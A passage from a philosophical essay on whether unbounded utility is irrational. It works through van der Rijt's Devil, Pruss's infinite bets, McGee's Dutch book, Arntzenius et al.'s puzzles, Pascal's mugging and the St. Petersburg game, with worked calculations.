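The Earth game later came up at Bankman-Fried's 2024 sentencing, after a jury had convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) describes how the judge dwelt on a former colleague's testimony that Bankman-Fried would flip a coin between destroying the world and making it at least twice as good. An appeals court has since upheld the conviction, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026), but his crimes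 have no bearing on whether he was right about the game.

### A Devil who raises the prize

The obvious way out is to reject risk neutrality. Bankman-Fried had defended it for his own money in a 2020 Twitter thread, arguing that the problems he wanted to solve would cost trillions, so his utility was closer to linear than to logarithmic. Sarah Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, replies that large donors also face diminishing returns, because they fund the best projects first and weaker ones later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, thought of persuading Bankman-Fried to weight money logarithmically. A risk-averse agent would refuse Cowen's game. With square-root utility, for instance, the expected utility of playing is 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for keeping a single Earth.

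But risk aversion protects this agent only from this prize. In *The Ruin of Homo Oeconomicus*, the philosopher Jan-Willem van der Rijt (2006) imagines a Devil with unlimited wealth who wants to ruin people but doesn't cheat and can act only with their consent. He offers a 99.9% chance of multiplying the agent's wealth by 100 and a 0.1% chance of taking all of it, and he repeats the offer after every win. If the agent hesitates, he raises the multiplier until the agent agrees, without changing the probabilities. The agent's chance of still having any money falls below one half after 693 rounds and is about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. If the game continues indefinitely, the agent loses everything with probability one.

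The bets ruin the standard risk-averse agent of economics textbooks. Van der Rijt assumes that this agent's utility is zero at zero wealth and has no upper limit.

Square-root utility shows how this works. An agent with wealth w accepts a chance p of having m times as much, and otherwise nothing, when

p√(mw) > √w, which means m > 1/p²

Wealth cancels out, so the multiplier needed for the agent to accept a bet is the same at every level of wealth. With a 99.9% chance of winning, the agent needs to gain only about 0.2%. With a 51% chance, its wealth must grow by a factor of more than 3.84. Suppose the Devil offers to quadruple the agent's wealth at 51%. Quadrupling wealth doubles utility, so each round multiplies expected utility by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The table for Cowen's game then applies exactly to this agent, with units of utility in place of Earths.

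Other agents become harder to tempt as they grow richer, which is why the Devil has to be able to raise the prize. Take an agent with utility ln(1 + w), which is zero at zero wealth and grows very slowly. Starting with one dollar, it accepts the hundredfold offer until it has won 999 times in a row and owns 10¹⁹⁹⁸ dollars. There it hesitates, because a 99.9% chance of a hundred times as much no longer makes up for the risk. An offer of a thousand times as much changes its mind. (The chance of getting that far is about 37%.)

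### Demonic susceptibility

Van der Rijt calls an agent's weakness in the face of such offers demonic susceptibility. An agent has it if there is some probability p, above zero and below one, for which the Devil can always find a tempting prize. In symbols, for every level of wealth x there is another level x′ such that

p × U(x′) > U(x)

where U is the agent's utility function. The theorem is that an agent is susceptible in this sense if and only if its utility is unbounded.

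Suppose first that utility is unbounded. Choose any p and x. Then U(x)/p is a finite number, and because utility has no upper limit, some level of wealth x′ has U(x′) > U(x)/p. Multiplying both sides by p gives p × U(x′) > U(x), so the Devil can offer x′ as the prize.

For the other direction, if the agent is susceptible at some p and starts with wealth x₀, which has positive utility, the Devil can find a prize x₁ with U(x₁) > U(x₀)/p. From x₁ he can find x₂ with U(x₂) > U(x₀)/p², and after n steps he has a prize with utility above U(x₀)/pⁿ. Since p is less than one, U(x₀)/pⁿ grows without limit, so utility is unbounded. Van der Rijt proves this half by contradiction. If M were the least upper bound on utility, some level of wealth would have a utility of at least pM, and a prize that tempted the agent there would need a utility above M, which is impossible.

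The first half of the proof works for any probability of winning p, however small. So if the Devil can always tempt an agent with a 99.9% chance of winning, he can also always tempt it with a one-in-a-million chance by offering a large enough prize. The square-root agent would accept that bet for any prize over 10¹² times its present wealth.

The Devil could also persuade the agent to bet by improving its chances instead of the prize, but van der Rijt points out that ruin would then not be guaranteed. If the chance of losing were 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, an agent that never stopped would have a 1/2 chance of never losing.

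An agent with bounded utility is safe from certain ruin whatever the Devil does with the odds. Suppose that its utility cannot exceed M, that ruin has a utility of zero, and that it starts with a utility of U₀. It accepts only bets that raise its expected utility, so after any number of them its expected utility is still at least U₀. If q is the chance that it has gone broke by then, its expected utility is at most (1 − q)M. Putting these together,

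q ≤ 1 − U₀/M

The earlier CARA agent has utility proportional to 1 − e^(−0.01w). With 100 dollars, it already has 63% of its maximum possible utility, so no series of favourable bets can give it more than a 37% chance of ruin. Its risk is much lower with the Devil's opening offer. It accepts once, with a 99.9% chance of reaching 10,000 dollars, and if it wins it stops for good, because above 691 dollars no prize is worth a 0.1% risk of losing everything. It still prefers more money to less, because its utility approaches a ceiling without reaching it. Van der Rijt thinks this matters, since economists would resist a theory on which people are at some point satisfied.

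In the St. Petersburg game, an agent pays heavily for a gamble of infinite expected value. The Devil's bets, by contrast, can leave expected utility almost unchanged. Suppose a square-root agent has 100 dollars, and so a utility of 10. The Devil keeps the chance of winning at 51% and offers a multiplier slightly above the minimum for a favourable bet, about 3.84, moving closer to that minimum each round. He can choose the multipliers so that every round is favourable but expected utility never exceeds 10.1, however many rounds are played. Van der Rijt, who takes never stopping to be the agent's best strategy, concludes that the Devil can bring about certain ruin by offering an arbitrarily small total gain in expected utility.

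### When zero wealth is infinitely bad

The theorem depends on ruin having a finite utility. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, yet an agent with utility ln w refuses the Devil's wager at every multiplier, because no prize can make up for any chance of ending with nothing. Under Aaronson's suggestion, it seems an agent could have unbounded utility and still never accept a bet that might ruin it.

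The Devil can't ruin the agent by repeating the same bet if each loss leaves the agent some of its wealth. Suppose each round multiplies the agent's wealth by m with probability p and otherwise cuts it to a small fraction f of its current value. The agent accepts if p ln m + (1 − p) ln f is positive. This expression is also the average growth of the logarithm of its wealth per round, so the agent gets richer over a long series of these bets.

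A series of different favourable bets can lead to certain ruin. In *Expected utility maximization*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) describes an agent that lives forever and receives one offer a day. On day n, it can give up half a unit of utility for a 2⁻ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ units. The expected winnings are 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ, or one unit, so each bet has an average net gain of half a unit, and an agent that maximises expected utility accepts every offer.

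The chance of winning on day 11 or later is at most 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + …, which adds up to 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Likewise, the chance of any win after day k is at most 2⁻ᵏ. To win infinitely often, the agent would have to win after day k for every k, so the probability of this is at most 2⁻ᵏ for every k and must be zero. This is a case of the Borel–Cantelli lemma: if the probabilities of a series of events add up to a finite number, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. The events need not be independent.

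So with probability one there is a last win, after which the agent keeps paying half a unit a day. No win is large enough to cover this forever. A win on day 10 brings in 1,024 units, which covers 2,048 days of play, but the chance of any win after day 10 is less than one in a thousand. Once these payments exceed its total winnings, the agent's total utility falls below its starting point and keeps falling without limit.

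For an agent with utility ln w, paying half a unit means giving up about 39% of its wealth. Winning on the first day multiplies its wealth by about 4.5 overall, and winning on the tenth multiplies it by a number with 445 digits. If the days are independent, the agent has a 29% chance of never winning. Without a win, 100 dollars shrink to 67 cents in ten days and to less than half a cent in twenty. If the agent does win, the decline comes later. Either way, the logarithm of its wealth goes to minus infinity, so its wealth tends to zero. It never reaches zero, so the agent can always make another bet, but its wealth eventually falls below any given amount and stays there.

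Each of Pruss's bets raises the expected logarithm of wealth, so an agent that follows Aaronson's advice accepts them all. An agent whose utility has an upper limit can't face the same series, even if its utility has no lower limit, because beyond some day no prize is worth 2ⁿ units to it. For example, if an agent with utility −1/w starts with 100 dollars and accepts only favourable bets, its chance of being down to its last dollar can never exceed 1%, since a greater chance would bring its expected utility below the −0.01 it started with.

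Pruss also gives a version with infinitely many people, in which the nth person is offered only the bet for day n. If everyone accepts, then with probability one a finite number of people win a finite total, while infinitely many lose half a unit each. He finds this version especially compelling because each person faces a single bet and no one's choice or luck affects anyone else's.

### Stakes, rounds and prizes

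Cowen's game and the Devil's lead to ruin because the agent must risk everything in each round. The gambler with 50 units who bet one unit at a time had the same 51% chance of winning each bet as the agent in Cowen's game, but only a 13.5% risk of ever going broke. If the gambler instead stakes 2% of current wealth, as Kelly's rule prescribes at these odds, the typical fortune grows about sevenfold over 10,000 bets. Holding something back does not always prevent ruin, though, as the logarithmic agent keeps 61% of its wealth every day and still sinks towards zero.

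Ruin is certain only if play never ends. After any finite number of rounds, a player of Cowen's game still has some chance of survival, though it can quickly become negligible. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma*, based on an argument by Wei Dai, describes a finite chain of trades. An agent has an 80% chance of living for 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ years, and otherwise dies within the hour. Each trade lowers its chance of survival by one part in a million and replaces a lifespan of x years with one of 10ˣ years. After about 2.3 billion trades, its chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Making utility logarithmic in lifespan would not make the trades unfavourable, because the logarithm of the new lifespan is the old lifespan, which is itself enormous.

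Pruss shortens his own example in a similar way. Suppose the game lasts 200 days, and after day 100 the agent decides whether to play the rest. Playing the rest has an expected gain of 50 units, but the chance of winning anything is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and an agent that wins nothing loses 50 units. If the agent's utility is logarithmic in money and it has a trillion dollars, losing 50 units would leave it with far less than a cent.

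The agent keeps betting because the prizes are unlimited. If wealth is capped at 10¹⁵ dollars, as in Levy's examples, a square-root agent that starts with 100 dollars and faces the Devil's 99.9% wager reaches the cap after seven wins and stops, with a total risk of ruin of about 0.7%. Van der Rijt accepts that real wealth is limited, but replies that any ordinary utility function is bounded over a limited range, so his theorem stands. A cap gives much less protection when the odds are worse. If each bet gives the same agent a 51% chance of quadrupling its money, it is willing to play 21 rounds before the cap makes the next one unattractive, and its chance of surviving all 21 is about 1 in 1.4 million.

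Growing prizes also explain why the long-run arguments for maximising expected value do not apply to Pruss's first series of bets. Zhao and the blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* both set aside cases in which one decision's stakes are far larger than all the others. In Pruss's series, each day's prize is larger than all the earlier prizes put together.

The prizes don't need to grow that fast. A follow-up paper, *The Law of Large Numbers and infinite run payoffs* (Pruss 2022), gives a series of bets numbered from n = 2. On bet n, the agent wins n units with a chance of 1/n² and otherwise loses 1/(2n) of a unit. Each bet is favourable, by a little over 1/(2n) of a unit. The chances of winning add up to a finite number, so the wins eventually stop, while the losses of 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on add up to infinity. The law of large numbers still holds, because the average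 result per bet and the average expected gain both approach zero, but the total falls without limit. If each bet's expected gain stayed above some fixed positive amount and the law still held, the total would grow without limit, and an agent that accepted every bet would end up ahead of one that refused them all.

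## Does certain ruin show that unbounded utility is irrational?

An agent with unbounded utility will always accept another of the Devil's bets if the prize is large enough, and van der Rijt concludes that economists should assume utility to be bounded. His argument relies on the claim that playing for ever is the agent's best strategy, but in an endless game it is the agent's worst. If it were the best, the agent would have a serious problem, because following its own theory perfectly would leave it with nothing. When the number of rounds is fixed, the agent has no reason to regret its plan.

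### Games with a last round

*Triple or nothing paradox*, an online discussion, starts with a simple version of the problem. A gambler with one dollar can bet everything on a fair coin toss, tripling the money on heads and losing it all on tails. After each win, the gambler can bet again on the same terms. A plan to play n rounds has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending with 3ⁿ dollars, so its expected payout is 1.5ⁿ dollars.

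Suppose that the casino closes after ten rounds and that the gambler values every dollar equally. Playing all ten rounds has an expected payout of about 58 dollars, more than any shorter plan. Working backwards gives the same plan, because the last round is worth playing for anyone who reaches it, so the ninth is too, and so is every earlier round. The gambler would therefore stick to the plan at each round, whereas Samuelson's colleague might refuse a hundred tosses offered one at a time after agreeing to take them as a set. The gambler will almost certainly go broke, since the chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024. But going broke would not show that the plan was a mistake, given what the gambler knew at the start.

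Someone could still object that a tiny chance of $59,049 shouldn't outweigh an almost certain loss. The same objection applies to buying a single $1 lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,024 chance of paying $59,049, so it doesn't depend on repeated betting. An argument from certain ruin has to show that the agent does badly by its own standards, and ruin is certain only if the game has no last round.

### What playing for ever is worth

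In an appendix, van der Rijt compares the agent's strategies by the round in which it plans to stop. Let p be the chance of winning a round and Uₜ the utility of the agent's wealth after t wins. Ruin has a utility of zero, so a plan to stop after t rounds has an expected utility of pᵗUₜ. The Devil chooses the prizes so that each extra round is an improvement:

U₀ < pU₁ < p²U₂ < p³U₃ < …

Van der Rijt infers from this that never stopping is the dominant strategy, and he sets its expected utility equal to the limit of the series. This limit is at most 10.1 for the square-root agent that starts with a utility of 10 and faces the Devil's least generous offers.

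Certain ruin does not show that unbounded utility is irrational. An agent that never stops betting will, with probability one, lose a round and be left with nothing. An endless run of wins has probability zero and adds nothing to the average. Never stopping therefore has an expected utility of zero, which is less than the 10 from refusing the first bet. Every plan to stop after a given round is worth more than 10.

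Van der Rijt also describes the whole game as a single lottery, in which each winning coin toss multiplies the agent's wealth and play continues until a losing toss wipes it out. He holds that accepting this lottery is rational, but it pays nothing with probability one, so any agent that maximises expected utility and has something to lose would reject it. The Devil therefore has to offer the game one round at a time to lead such an agent to certain ruin.

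### Why the limit gives the wrong answer

In Cowen's double-or-nothing game with the Earth, a plan to play n rounds yields 2ⁿ Earths with probability 0.51ⁿ and otherwise none. If a loss comes in round seven, for example, every plan of seven or more rounds yields nothing. A loss eventually comes with probability one, so the yield goes to zero with probability one as plans get longer. The expected yield, 1.02ⁿ, still grows without limit, and all of it comes from the outcome in which the agent wins all n rounds. If the agent never stops, even an unbroken run of wins yields nothing, because the agent collects only when it stops.

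A limit of averages equals the average of the limit only under certain conditions. By the dominated convergence theorem, it is sufficient that a single quantity with a finite average is at least as large as every payoff in the series. A fixed ceiling on the payoffs meets this condition. If utility can't exceed M, a plan to play n rounds of Cowen's game is worth at most M × 0.51ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. An agent with bounded utility can therefore see from the value of long plans that playing for ever would be a disaster. If utility is unbounded, the value of a plan can keep rising with its length.

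Even after the error about never stopping is corrected, a real difficulty remains. There is no best plan, because every plan with a last round is worse than the same plan with one more round. An agent that compares only "stop now" with "play once more and then stop" will play every time. One contributor to *Triple or nothing paradox* points out that this comparison is flawed because the agent calculates as if the next round were its last but then keeps playing.

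Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that refusing a bet ends the game for good, and that the agent correctly predicts its own later choices. If it would stop at some later round, playing until then is better than stopping now, so it should play. If it would never stop, playing on is worth nothing, so it should stop now. It should therefore stop at a given round only if it would never stop at a later one. But then it would be making a mistake in the next round, where it should stop for the same reason, so no pattern of choices is right at every round.

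### McGee's airtight Dutch book

In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee found a related problem that doesn't require a sequence of rounds. It is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The bets are on a fair coin that is tossed until it lands tails. The table gives the version from Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, for an agent that values every pound equally.

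| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | +1 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | +1 |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | +1 |
| All bets, without end | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 5 also wins 192 pounds if the first tails comes on toss 5, bet 6 loses 192 pounds in the same case, and so on. Each bet has an expected gain of one pound, but an agent that accepts all of them loses one pound however the coin lands, because the next bet cancels each large win.

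An agent that accepts only finitely many of the bets has a positive expected gain. With the first ten, the agent wins 11,263 pounds if the first tails comes on toss 10, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and otherwise loses one pound. The expected gain is exactly ten pounds. The first n bets have an expected gain of n pounds, but accepting all of them loses one pound. The Devil's game has the same structure, with ruin in place of the small loss. With larger prizes, the same problem would arise for any agent with unbounded utility.

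McGee concluded that in such situations "no rational plan of action is available". Lopez-Wild accepts this, and agrees with Pettigrew that an unavoidable loss is no sign of irrationality. But an agent can easily avoid the loss by taking only the first ten bets, or the first million. It can't take the best selection of bets, since none exists.

### Wine, roubles and an apple

If the problem is that no plan is best, capping utility won't always solve it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Pollock asks when the owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, should drink it. Waiting another day is always better than drinking today, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine.

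Van der Rijt considers this the puzzle most similar to his own, but stresses that the wine involves no risk. Its owner could have the better wine for certain by waiting, whereas the Devil's victim can be certain only of ruin. The wine puzzle is still awkward for his conclusion, because it also arises when utility is bounded. Suppose that drinking the wine on day n has a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and so on without ever reaching 1. An owner who always trades the current day's wine for the next day's gains from each trade but ends up with nothing. An upper limit on utility therefore restricts the chance of ruin from favourable bets, but does not prevent ruin from endless delay.

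A limit on utility does help in one way. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case in which God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If utility has a limit, a very long life comes close to it, so the person can pick a large number of years and know that the exact choice matters little. Likewise, the owner of the wine can drink it on day ten and get 99.9% of the utility it could ever provide. But if every year of life counts equally, there is no best lifespan to come close to, and the theory can only rank longer lives above shorter ones.

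Two more of their puzzles end badly for agents with bounded utility. In one, a bank offers a man ten numbered roubles at noon if he then burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. It repeats the offer at 12:30, at 12:45 and so on, infinitely many times before one o'clock. Each offer adds nine roubles to his pile, so he accepts every one, and would do so even if his utility approached a ceiling as he grew richer. At one o'clock he has no roubles, because he burned rouble 1 after the first offer, rouble 2 after the second, and so on. The puzzle comes from Barrett and Arntzenius's *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, where an agent that makes the largest possible profit on each of infinitely many transactions ends up worse off than one that makes the smallest.

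The other puzzle involves no large quantities. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. Satan asks her to consider the pieces one at a time. Whatever she does about the others, taking one more piece gives her more apple and can't change whether she has to leave. Eve reasons this way about every piece, so she eats the whole apple and loses the Garden.

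### Too many decisions?

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude from such cases that the problem comes from making infinitely many decisions, not from unbounded utility. They treat it differently depending on whether the agent makes those decisions all at once or in sequence.

If Eve decides all at once, she chooses among complete sets of pieces. Satan is right that adding a given piece to any set improves it. If she had finitely many options, it would follow that she should choose a set containing that piece. For example, if someone's green trousers go best with every combination of their other clothes, they should wear the green trousers, because a finite wardrobe has a best outfit and that outfit must include them. Eve has no best set, so this reasoning fails. She should take some large finite number of pieces, and an agent facing McGee's bets should accept some large finite number of them.

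If Eve decides in sequence, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself, that is, make a plan that she will be unable to break. With this power she can commit herself to a million pieces and no more. Without it, and if she is sure that taking one piece has no influence on her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, and so does best for Eve by recommending piece 37. Every other adviser is in the same position. Eve's loss is then the result of her inability to bind herself, and her rationality is not at fault. (An evidential decision theorist could disagree, since one adviser's refusal may be evidence that similar advisers will refuse.)

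Whether this covers the Devil's victim depends on whether refusing an offer ends the game. If it does, the case differs from Eve's, because an agent that would otherwise play for ever does better to stop at once. In van der Rijt's story, however, the Devil responds to hesitation with another offer. Suppose he repeats his offer of a 51% chance to quadruple a square-root agent's wealth, whether or not the agent accepted the last one. If the agent will accept only finitely many later offers, accepting this one too raises its expected utility. If it will accept infinitely many, it will go broke whatever it does now. Accepting is therefore never worse, as in Eve's case, and Arntzenius and colleagues would have to say that the agent goes broke without making a mistake.

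This reasoning also undermines many other uses of Dutch books. They normally show irrationality because someone who approves of each bet seems committed to approving of the whole set. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this for finite sets and reject it for infinite ones. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines possible solutions to such puzzles and concludes that, if they fail, the examples show money-pump arguments to be invalid. (A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than before.)

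Their diagnosis leaves out a difference between the gambling cases and the rest. When an agent accepts all of McGee's bets, or plays the Devil's game for ever, its wealth settles at a final amount after a finite number of bets, with probability one. The final outcome is therefore the limit of the earlier ones, but the expected utilities of the earlier outcomes do not converge to the expected utility of the final one. If utility were bounded as well as continuous, they would converge, and an agent whose expected utility rose with each bet would finish with a higher expected utility than it started with. In the cases of the wine, the roubles and the apple, the final outcome is not the limit of the earlier ones, since a pile that has grown at every step is gone at the end. No restriction on the size of utilities can prevent that. So agents with bounded utility also face problems with infinite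 sequences of choices, but unbounded utility is part of the cause when favourable bets lead to ruin.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that certain ruin requires unlimited good, not unbounded utility. They take a version of McGee's bets with slightly smaller prizes, divide each bet into many one-dollar bets, and give each of these to a different person. Everyone then has a favourable bet with small stakes, which even a person with bounded utility can accept, but the group is sure to lose. In their version, winning is only half as likely as losing and the winnings per dollar staked shrink towards two, so risk-averse people would refuse the later bets, though larger prizes would solve this problem. The example shows that a group can be sure to lose even if no member has unbounded utility, but it does not show that a single agent with bounded utility can be.

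### A loss after two decisions

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a loss that involves only two decisions. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2 dollars if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. A stranger across town offers her 100 dollars and a ticket to a separate game of the same kind in exchange for hers. The ride there costs 50 dollars, so the trip looks worthwhile. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won 16 dollars. She now prefers to keep her own ticket, and goes home 50 dollars poorer.

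Lin would have kept her own ticket whatever the stranger's ticket had won, because any prize would have been finite. If she had stayed at home, she would have had the same ticket and 50 dollars more. She also had options that no other option was sure to beat, so she can't argue that every choice had a better alternative, as an agent facing McGee's bets can.

Russell and Isaacs separate two arguments in the work of Arntzenius and colleagues. The first, that choosing a beaten option is no fault when every option is beaten, is about infinity but doesn't apply to Lin. The second is that each of an agent's choices can be rational even if together they lead to disaster. This argument doesn't depend on infinity, so it would excuse not only Lin but also agents that lose money through a finite series of choices because they violate the standard axioms. Anyone who uses such losses to defend expected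 utility theory in finite cases therefore has the same reason to object to Lin's preferences.

Lin's loss is a better argument against unbounded utility than certain ruin because it doesn't require endless play. But it does require a gamble with infinitely many possible payouts, while each of the Devil's bets has only finitely many.

### Fixing a stopping rule

The most direct defence against the Devil is to decide beforehand how many rounds to play. *Triple or nothing paradox* suggests comparing whole rules instead of single bets. The rule "always bet" is worth nothing, "bet once" is better, and "bet twice" is better still. The agent's problem is then like being offered as many dollars as you name. Naming no number would be foolish, but there is no best number to name, because a larger one always pays more.

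An agent with a stopping rule can avoid certain ruin, but the rule can't come from maximising expected utility. Whatever number of rounds the agent picks, a larger number has both a higher expected utility and a higher chance of ruin. With the Devil's 99.9% chance of winning each round, an agent that stops after 100 rounds has a 9.5% chance of ruin, and one that stops after 1,000 has a 63% chance. The chance of ruin approaches one as the number of rounds increases.

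The agent must also keep to the rule when its last round comes. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that a plan the agent is free to drop gives no protection, because one more round will look as good then as it did before. Even a nearly perfect commitment may fail. If Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she will take infinitely many with probability one. Likewise, an agent with the same independent chance of accepting each of the Devil's endless daily offers will give in infinitely often and eventually go broke.

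Stefánsson denied that a rational agent would stick to a plan against its present preferences, and Russell and Isaacs also criticize this solution. They say that under it, decision theory would guide Lin in only one very special decision. Binding also has the odd consequence that a casino would help the agent by announcing a closing time, although the announcement only takes options away. An agent that could choose well among its options would never need such help.

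### Doubting the offer

One reply is that a real person who met the Devil would probably not believe him. This has some force, because the agent's calculation depends on the probability of receiving the prize, and a stranger who promises unlimited wealth is almost certainly lying.

However, doubt alone mostly just increases the prize that the Devil must offer. Suppose that a square-root agent thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the Devil will pay what he owes. Before, with a 51% chance of winning, it would bet if a win multiplied its wealth by more than 3.84. Now a win must multiply its wealth by more than about 3.8 million, and the Devil can offer four million. If he pays, the agent has some reason to trust him more in the next round. To be safe from every offer, the agent must believe that the chance of payment falls at least as fast as the utility of the promised prize rises.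 An agent might have good grounds for believing this, but unbounded utility does not require it.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers a subtler doubt, about the agent's own estimates. The paper is a dialogue in which a mugger offers Pascal an enormous number of happy days for his wallet. Pascal values every happy day equally and values his wallet at one such day. Half the muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate of this chance, then offers enough days to make the expected gain 1.5 days by that estimate.

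If Pascal guesses that the mugger is the more honest type, the offer is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. The average chance of honesty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the offer is worth only 0.75 days and he should plan to refuse it. If he guesses that the mugger is the less honest type, the offer is 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth about 7,500, and he should plan to accept. Allowing for his own errors therefore leads Pascal to refuse muggers who seem more honest and accept offers from those who seem less honest. It also doesn't protect him from a mugger of either type who offers enough. If he guesses that the mugger is the more honest type and values the offer at 100 days, it is still worth about 50 after the correction. Russell argues more generally that allowing for error reduces an offer's value by some finite factor, which a large enough prize can always offset.

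Those who defend an agent with unbounded utility by appealing to its doubts about the Devil therefore concede that it would be in danger if it met a Devil it had reason to trust. They defend the agent's conduct without changing its preferences.

### No bookmaker has unlimited means

The last reply is that nobody could make these offers. Lopez-Wild observes that any real betting involves a fixed amount of cash. His own solution is to consider an infinite set of bets only if the average result of the whole set is the limit of the averages of its finite parts. McGee's bets fail this condition.

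A limit on the bookmaker's funds makes an endless game finite, and the agent then has a best plan, though not always a safe one. Even with wealth capped at 10¹⁵ dollars, the square-root agent with a 51% chance of quadrupling its money each round had only a 1 in 1.4 million chance of surviving all the rounds it was willing to play, so ruin was still almost certain. The agent has no reason to regret this plan, but people who found the endless game disturbing may not feel much better about the finite one.

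Arntzenius and colleagues reject one form of this defence, which bans infinite cases from decision theory. They call the ban a "craven line of retreat" and would use it only as a last resort. They think decision theory should apply to any coherent agent, including one that would always trade a sure dollar for some small chance of a long enough life.

Van der Rijt answers that a limit on wealth bounds any ordinary utility function. The square-root function, for example, can't exceed about 32 million if nobody can own more than 10¹⁵ dollars. So he thinks people who reply that the Devil's wealth is impossible have accepted the bounded utility he recommends.

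They have accepted less than he suggests. A limited supply bounds the utility of everything that can happen for every agent, whatever its preferences. An agent with square-root utility therefore meets the requirement of bounded utility without changing how it would compare any two fortunes. If bounded utility means only this, the threat of ruin gives nobody a reason to revise their preferences. A stronger requirement would also put a ceiling on an agent's utility for imaginary fortunes, but the limited supply of real ones doesn't impose that ceiling.

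The reply about limited means also depends on the agent knowing that the limit exists. The prizes in these arguments can be years of life or inhabited planets instead of dollars, and an agent may not be sure that the universe contains a finite number of years or planets. If it assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to an unlimited supply, the Devil can make up for the low probability by offering a prize with about a billion times the utility.

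## What does it cost to bound utility, or to leave it unbounded?

A limited supply of prizes does little to protect an agent that isn't sure the limit exists. An upper bound on the utility function protects the agent whatever it believes about the universe. But the bound also affects choices that have nothing to do with the Devil, and some of these effects are hard to accept.

### An agent with a ceiling

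Suppose an agent with wealth w has utility u(w) = w/(w + 1). Its utility is 0 at zero wealth and one half at a wealth of 1, and approaches 1 as wealth grows but never reaches it. The Devil offers a 90% chance of doubling the agent's wealth and a 10% chance of taking all of it. When the agent no longer wants the bet, the Devil raises the prize.

| Wealth | Utility of stopping | Prize for winning | Expected utility of playing | Choice | Total risk of ruin |
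|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Double | 0.9 × 0.667 = 0.600 | Play | 10% |
| 2 | 0.667 | Double | 0.9 × 0.800 = 0.720 | Play | 19% |
| 4 | 0.800 | Double | 0.9 × 0.889 = 0.800 | Indifferent | 19% if it stops |
| 4 | 0.800 | A hundredfold | 0.9 × 0.998 = 0.898 | Play | 27.1% |
| 400 | 0.998 | Any prize | Less than 0.900 | Stop | 27.1% |

Ruin is possible but no longer certain. At a wealth of 400, the agent's utility is so close to its upper bound that the agent would reject any gamble with more than a 0.25% risk of ruin, however large the prize.

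The ceiling on utility doesn't make the agent cautious while it is poor. With a wealth of 1, it would accept a single bet with a 50.1% chance of winning 1,000 and a 49.9% chance of ruin. This is almost the highest risk of ruin it can face from favourable bets, because it starts with half of its maximum utility.

### The St. Petersburg game

A single gamble is enough to make the case against unbounded utility, without an endless series of bets. In the St. Petersburg game, for which Lin held a ticket, the prizes start at 2 dollars and keep doubling, while their probabilities start at 1/2 and keep halving. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the average payout, which is therefore infinite. An agent that values every dollar equally should pay any finite price to play, even though it has a 75% chance of winning no more than 4 dollars.

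The mathematicians Nicolaus Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramér corresponded about the St. Petersburg problem, which Bernoulli had raised in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the idea of a ceiling on utility to a letter Cramér sent Bernoulli in 1728. Cramér wrote that a sensible man would get no more from a vast prize than from 10 or 20 million coins. If prizes above 2²⁴ dollars (about 17 million) are worth no more than 2²⁴ dollars, the game is worth 25 dollars. The first 24 possible results add a dollar each, and all the others together add one more.

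Cramér also suggested that the value of money might rise with the square root of the amount, and Daniel Bernoulli later proposed the logarithm. Under either function, the original game is worth a modest amount of money. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other money would value it at 4 dollars.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of money, the game can pay 100 dollars, then 10,000, then 100 million, squaring the prize each time. These prizes have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the expected utility is infinite. The same method works for every unbounded utility function, because for each n some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. For the agent with utility w/(w + 1), no list of prizes can have an expected utility above 1.

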